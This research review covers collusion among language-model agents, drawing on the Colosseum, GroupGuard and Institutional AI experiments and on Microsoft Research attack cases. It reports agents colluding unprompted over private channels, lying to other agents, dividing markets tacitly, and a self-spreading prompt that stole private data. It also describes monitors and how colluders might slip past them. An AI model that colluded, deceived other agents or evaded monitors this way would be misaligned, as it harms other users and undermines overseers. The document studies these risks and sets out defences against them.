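| Honest agents pay what the average member paid in the previous round | 441 | 1,151 | 710 |

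Users who can rejoin under new names don't need accomplices to protect them, so an operator who fixed only the ratings would prevent none of the harm. In the last row, the honest agents' payments fall to 7 units after round one. They stay at 7 once the pool has excluded the independent free-riders, but keep falling if colluders remain.

Under the original assumptions, each colluder ends up with 310 units, only 10 more than by paying in every round. Independent users who knew that round ten was the last could also do better than by cheating at once if they paid for nine rounds and withheld in the tenth, when exclusion no longer matters. If all three did this, each would get 301 units and the others would lose only 63. Colluding instead earns the three 27 more units in total and costs everyone else 567 more.

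### Regret and coalition advantage

This arithmetic is easy because the honest agents follow a fixed rule. Language-model agents talk and improvise, so researchers have to run them to see how they behave. *Colosseum* does this with tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate what the agents should have achieved. Each task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which every agent controls certain choices, each with a short list of options. The total score, F, is the sum of scoring functions that each depend on a few of these choices, and all the agents are supposed to maximise it together.

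Suppose agents A, B and C each pick one of three jobs. The table shows how many points each agent earns for each job. Any agent that picks the same job as another loses 2 points.

| Agent | Report | Slides | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 2 |

There are 27 combinations. The best gives the slides to A, the minutes to B and the report to C, for a total of 16. Suppose that A and B care only about their own points. A says it has already started the report, C believes this and takes the minutes, and B takes the slides. A and B have 10 points between them instead of 7, but C has 2 instead of 9, and the total falls to 12.

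The regret is the gap between the best total and the actual one, here 16 − 12 = 4. *Colosseum* calls a coalition of two or more agents Δ-collusive if its choices lower the total by at least Δ. Since honest agents often miss the best total too, the experiments compare the colluders' results with the same agents' results under normal conditions.

The researchers also calculate the coalition advantage, because regret doesn't show who benefited. For each agent, they work out how many more points it could have had by changing only its own choice. They average this over the outsiders and subtract the average for the coalition. In the example, C could have had 5 more points, for a total of 7, by taking the report despite the clash. Neither A nor B could have done better, so the coalition advantage is 5. In the best arrangement, no agent could gain by switching alone, so the advantage is 0.

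Real agents may be only partly disloyal. The researchers represent this with a number λ between 0 and 1, and describe an agent as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × the group's total + λ × the coalition's objective.

If the coalition's objective is its own points, A and B prefer the second arrangement to the first once λ is above 4/7. The agents never calculate λ; researchers use it to distinguish how disloyal the instructions are from how disloyal the behaviour is. Researchers call it "unprompted collusion" when the instructions are loyal but the behaviour isn't.

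### What agents do with a private channel

The main experiment in *Colosseum* covered 19 models. Agents exchanged messages to plan and then chose their actions. In the control condition, they had only a public channel. In the second condition, two agents picked at random also had a private channel, but their instructions were unchanged and did not hint that they should collude. In the third, the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward. A language model, GPT-5.4, scored the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

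| Change from the control condition | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first figure is weak evidence that most models collude when they get the chance, though the paper's abstract claims something close to this. About half the models would show a rise by chance even if the channel had no effect. Averaged over all 19, the coalition advantage rose by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The rise in the collusion score is statistically solid but small, at 0.51 points on a scale where 1 means very weak hints. In one of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task and suggests that its partner take a different one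 to avoid duplication, which looks a lot like teamwork.

GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. The researchers ran it with 50 random starting points instead of ten, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They treat the result as exploratory because they picked the model for standing out in the first experiment.

The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication.

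Some pairs planned to collude and then acted much like honest agents, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Other agents may have already taken the best tasks. The researchers tested this explanation with Kimi K2 by letting the colluders act first. Acting first gained the colluders little, so they were probably failing to use the opportunities they had. With the same model, a plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward raised the pair's advantage more than instructions encouraging deception did.

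An operator who punished agents for suspicious messages would therefore punish some that had done no harm. The operator could also miss agents that had done harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote such terse messages that its collusion score didn't change when it had a private channel, whatever it went on to do.

### Roles, persuasion and network shape

A coalition's success depended heavily on which agents belonged to it. In a simulated hospital, most agents ran departments and one controlled the shared supplies. Coalitions that included the supplies agent and pursued their own reward had a normalised regret of 0.02 to 0.08, where 0 is the best possible result. The whole system's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as when all agents were honest. Coalitions of department agents that covertly pursued their own reward had a regret of 0.2 to 0.32. An operator who watched only the hospital's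 overall performance could therefore miss a successful coalition.

In a software team, colluders tried to persuade other agents to leave them the best tasks by presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming to be in charge, or offering favours. The researchers tested three models in three network shapes and concluded that misleading help worked most consistently. Their detailed results only partly support this. Misleading help and claims of authority each improved the coalition's outcome in five of the nine combinations of model and network, and offers of favours did so in three. Misleading help was safer, because the other two tactics sometimes led both colluders to go for the same task, which raised the coalition's regret by a factor of up to 2.8. With only five runs per combination, small differences between the tactics may be due to chance.

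The researchers also varied the number of adversaries. GPT-4.1-mini agents had to schedule meetings while the adversaries repeated a false claim that a certain agent would be away all week. In most network shapes, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries. The group's total score was less affected. When each adversary lied about a different agent, fewer agents believed the lies, but the group's score fell further. In fully connected and star-shaped networks, honest agents could check these claims with one another.

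Liars who concentrated on one victim hurt that victim more than scattered liars did, but they did less damage to the group. If scattered liars stand in for uncoordinated ones, this suggests that the added effect of coordination depends on whose losses the analyst counts. In the pool, three members who want a competitor expelled should agree on a target, whereas three vandals might do better to work separately.

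*Colosseum* tests two defences. In the first, a monitor read the private channel and posted any suspicious coordination in public, which reduced the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In the second, every agent could see a tamper-proof record of the victim's real availability, and belief in a lie about it fell from 8 cases in 40 to none. Only the second would help much against users who plan by phone, because the other agents can check the lie wherever the users agreed on it.

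### Coordinating in public

Colluders don't always need a private channel. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, tested attackers who could coordinate only through the group's ordinary conversation. Five agents, two of them malicious, had up to three rounds to answer general-knowledge questions, solve arithmetic problems or write code. The researchers tried three coordinated attacks:

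- false consensus, in which the attackers keep endorsing each other's answer;
- targeted suppression, in which they cast doubt on one honest agent whatever it says;
- group exclusion, in which they reject everything that any outsider says.

False consensus is most closely comparable to two attackers injecting false statements independently. The table shows how often the group gave a wrong answer, averaged over five sets of questions.

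| Model running the agents | Independent attackers | False consensus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4% | 52.0% | 19.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 53.6% | 6.2 points |

Both columns have the same number of attackers, so the gap between them approximates the added effect of coordination. But the prompts also differ, so some of the gap may come from better instructions. Luo and colleagues found a smaller gap of 5.3 points in a similar comparison.

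GroupGuard is also a defence. A monitoring agent labels each message as support, questioning or neutral information, and draws a graph of who supports and questions whom. It then looks for groups that are unusually loyal. For a group C, loyalty is

the total weight of support between members of C, divided by |C| × (|C| − 1),

where |C| is the number of members. The divisor counts the possible directed pairs, so the measure is the average support that one member gives another. To detect false consensus, the monitor combines loyalty with how hard the group attacks outsiders who disagree. To detect group exclusion, it combines loyalty with the share of outsiders attacked.

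The system then asks suspected agents trick questions that malicious and honest agents had answered differently in simulations. If an agent's answers suggest that it is malicious, the system stops passing its messages to the others. Average detection accuracy for each combination of model and attack was between 71% and 88%, usually only one or two percentage points better than G-Safeguard, an existing detector that needs training data. For the false consensus attack with DeepSeek, the trick questions raised accuracy from 63.4% with the graph alone to 83.2%. If accuracy here means the share of agents labelled correctly, labelling every agent honest would score 60%, so the graph alone added very little.

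The trick questions might fail against colluding users. In the experiment, the malicious agents had hostile prompts, which could show up in their answers. An agent whose user has merely told it to trust two reliable partners has no hostile aim to reveal, and the experiment didn't test this case. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might also imitate ordinary conversation to escape detection in the graph.

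### Written bans and enforced rules

A simpler precaution is to tell agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban with rules that carried penalties. They used a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With total output Q, the price of a good is

P = α − Q/β,

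where α is the price at which nobody buys and β controls how quickly the price falls. Two firms, each run by an AI agent, sold the same two goods over many rounds. The agents kept notes and saw past prices, outputs and profits, but couldn't send messages. They could still collude tacitly by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival.

To measure this, the researchers added up the squares of the firms' market shares in each good, which gives 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly, and calculated how unevenly each firm divided its output between the goods. They compared both measures with the non-cooperative equilibrium and gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). They tested six pairings of three models, with 90 runs for each set of rules.

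| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Under the enforced rules, a program checked the public market data for signs of collusion. It first warned a firm, then imposed fines that rose from 35% to 100% of the firm's profit for the round, and could suspend a firm that persisted. Firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The penalties therefore seem to have worked mostly by correcting firms after they had started to collude.

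The researchers give a condition under which penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from it, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Each of the three colluders in the pool gains only 1 unit a round, so a fine of 10 units would be enough if the pool caught them at least 10% of the time. A colluder whose employer pays 50 units to damage the pool would not be deterred by the same fine even if the pool always caught them.

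Under the enforced rules, each firm also learned every round what the program was monitoring, where the firm stood and how to recover. This advice may explain some of the improvement, since the firms under the written ban did not receive it. The collusion tier uses two of the quantities the program monitored, so a firm that learned to stay just below the limits would look nearly honest. Two owners could also agree by phone to cut output of both goods equally, which would raise prices but keep the tier low because neither firm would specialise.

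The experiment concerns tacit collusion between agents that no user had asked to collude. Its results are still discouraging for operators who rely on written rules, because colluding users can get around those rules even more easily. They write their own agents' instructions and can tell the agents that a particular arrangement is allowed.

### Attacks on a live network

The agents on Microsoft's internal platform already had a history, unlike those in most simulations, so Microsoft Research could see how an established network reacted to an attack.

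In one test, the attacker got one agent to post on the public forum accusing another of suspicious behaviour, then nudged a few others to support the accusation. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. The accuser wrote 108 of the comments. Another agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted in public, and the records did not connect the attacker to the thread.

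In the compute pool, a pile-on like this could supply the extra bad ratings that a small coalition needs to expel a member.

Two other attacks tricked agents into helping. In the first, a self-spreading message reached all six agents in a test group, collected private data from each, and circulated for more than 12 minutes before the agents hit their usage limits. In the second, the attacker asked one agent to act as a helpful guide to another. The guide wrote its own friendly questions and passed on the answers, which included a user's medical schedule. Neither agent's user knew what was happening. If several users' agents were found to have taken part in a theft, investigators would need to check who gave the instructions before suspecting collusion.

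One agent in the network wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. An analyst would be unlikely to predict this from the design. But colluding users could also write popular posts, and might teach other agents to trust the wrong people.

Each of these tests had a single attacker, sometimes with several accounts, so they are examples of lone misuse. Microsoft Research presents them as case studies and doesn't estimate how often such attacks would succeed or whether several people would do better than one.

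### How far to trust the tests

A successful attack in a simulation shows that the attack is possible in that system, but a failed attack shows much less. If an attack fails in each of 168 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.8%, since the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. That limit applies only to the strategies the researchers tried, and colluders who find a different one may succeed every time.

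The results also depend on the model and the wording of its instructions. In *Colosseum*, the private channel clearly helped one model in the exploratory test but had no reliable effect on the average across models. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, which *Colosseum* didn't measure. Developers replace models every few months, so last year's results may not apply to the agents people use now.

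The gap between simulated users and people is harder to deal with. Simulated users lack both the fears of human colluders and their freedom to change plans. These differences bias the results in opposite directions, so an analyst can't correct for them by adjusting the simulated figures up or down.

Researchers could learn more by adding people to a resource simulation such as GovSim. Some would direct malicious agents and plan together in private, while others with a stake in the resource would help the cooperative agents protect it. Honest users might stop some attacks that fool every agent, because a self-copying prompt can't take over a person. No study appears to have tested people and malicious agents working together against cooperative agents in this kind of simulation. People attacked agents in Shapira and colleagues' study and in the newsroom experiment, but those agents weren't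 trying to preserve a shared resource.

### An experiment that separates numbers from communication

The compute pool would be a suitable setting. Ten agents play ten rounds under the rule that counts every trade, and a human volunteer directs each adversarial agent. The number of adversarial users, k, is 2, 3 or 5. For each size, the researchers run four conditions:

| Condition | Do the adversarial users know who the others are? | Extra channel |
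|---|---|---|
| Strangers | No | None |
| Acquainted | Yes | None |
| Open channel | Yes | One that every player can read |
| Private channel | Yes | One that only they can read |

For the same k, the added effect of coordination is the harm in the private-channel condition minus the harm in the strangers condition. This effect can be broken down by comparing each condition with the next. The difference between strangers and acquainted users shows the effect of knowing one's partners. The next difference shows the effect of more communication, and the last shows the effect of secrecy, which *Colosseum* could not isolate.

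Every volunteer would need the same amount of time, the same model and the same explanation of how ratings work. Otherwise the private group might do better only because one member had discovered the weakness and told the rest. The researchers should pay each volunteer according to their own agent's earnings, so that betraying a partner can be profitable. In a further condition, one person could control all k accounts. If that person did more damage than k colluding people, the difference would measure how much the need for trust holds a coalition back.

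Volunteers in the private-channel condition would also leave a record of their plans, which the researchers could compare with what the agents then did. The researchers could ask the volunteers to agree not to communicate outside the experiment, but they couldn't be certain that everyone complied.

Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose the researchers expect the adversarial users to keep their places until the last round in 30% of groups in one condition and 50% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 90 groups in each condition. Twelve conditions would take 1,080 groups and 3,600 volunteers. A cheaper approach would be to run all twelve with AI players first, then use people only for groups of three in the strangers and private-channel conditions, which would take 540 volunteers. If people and AI players gave similar results in those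 two conditions, there would be more reason to trust the simulations for the other ten.
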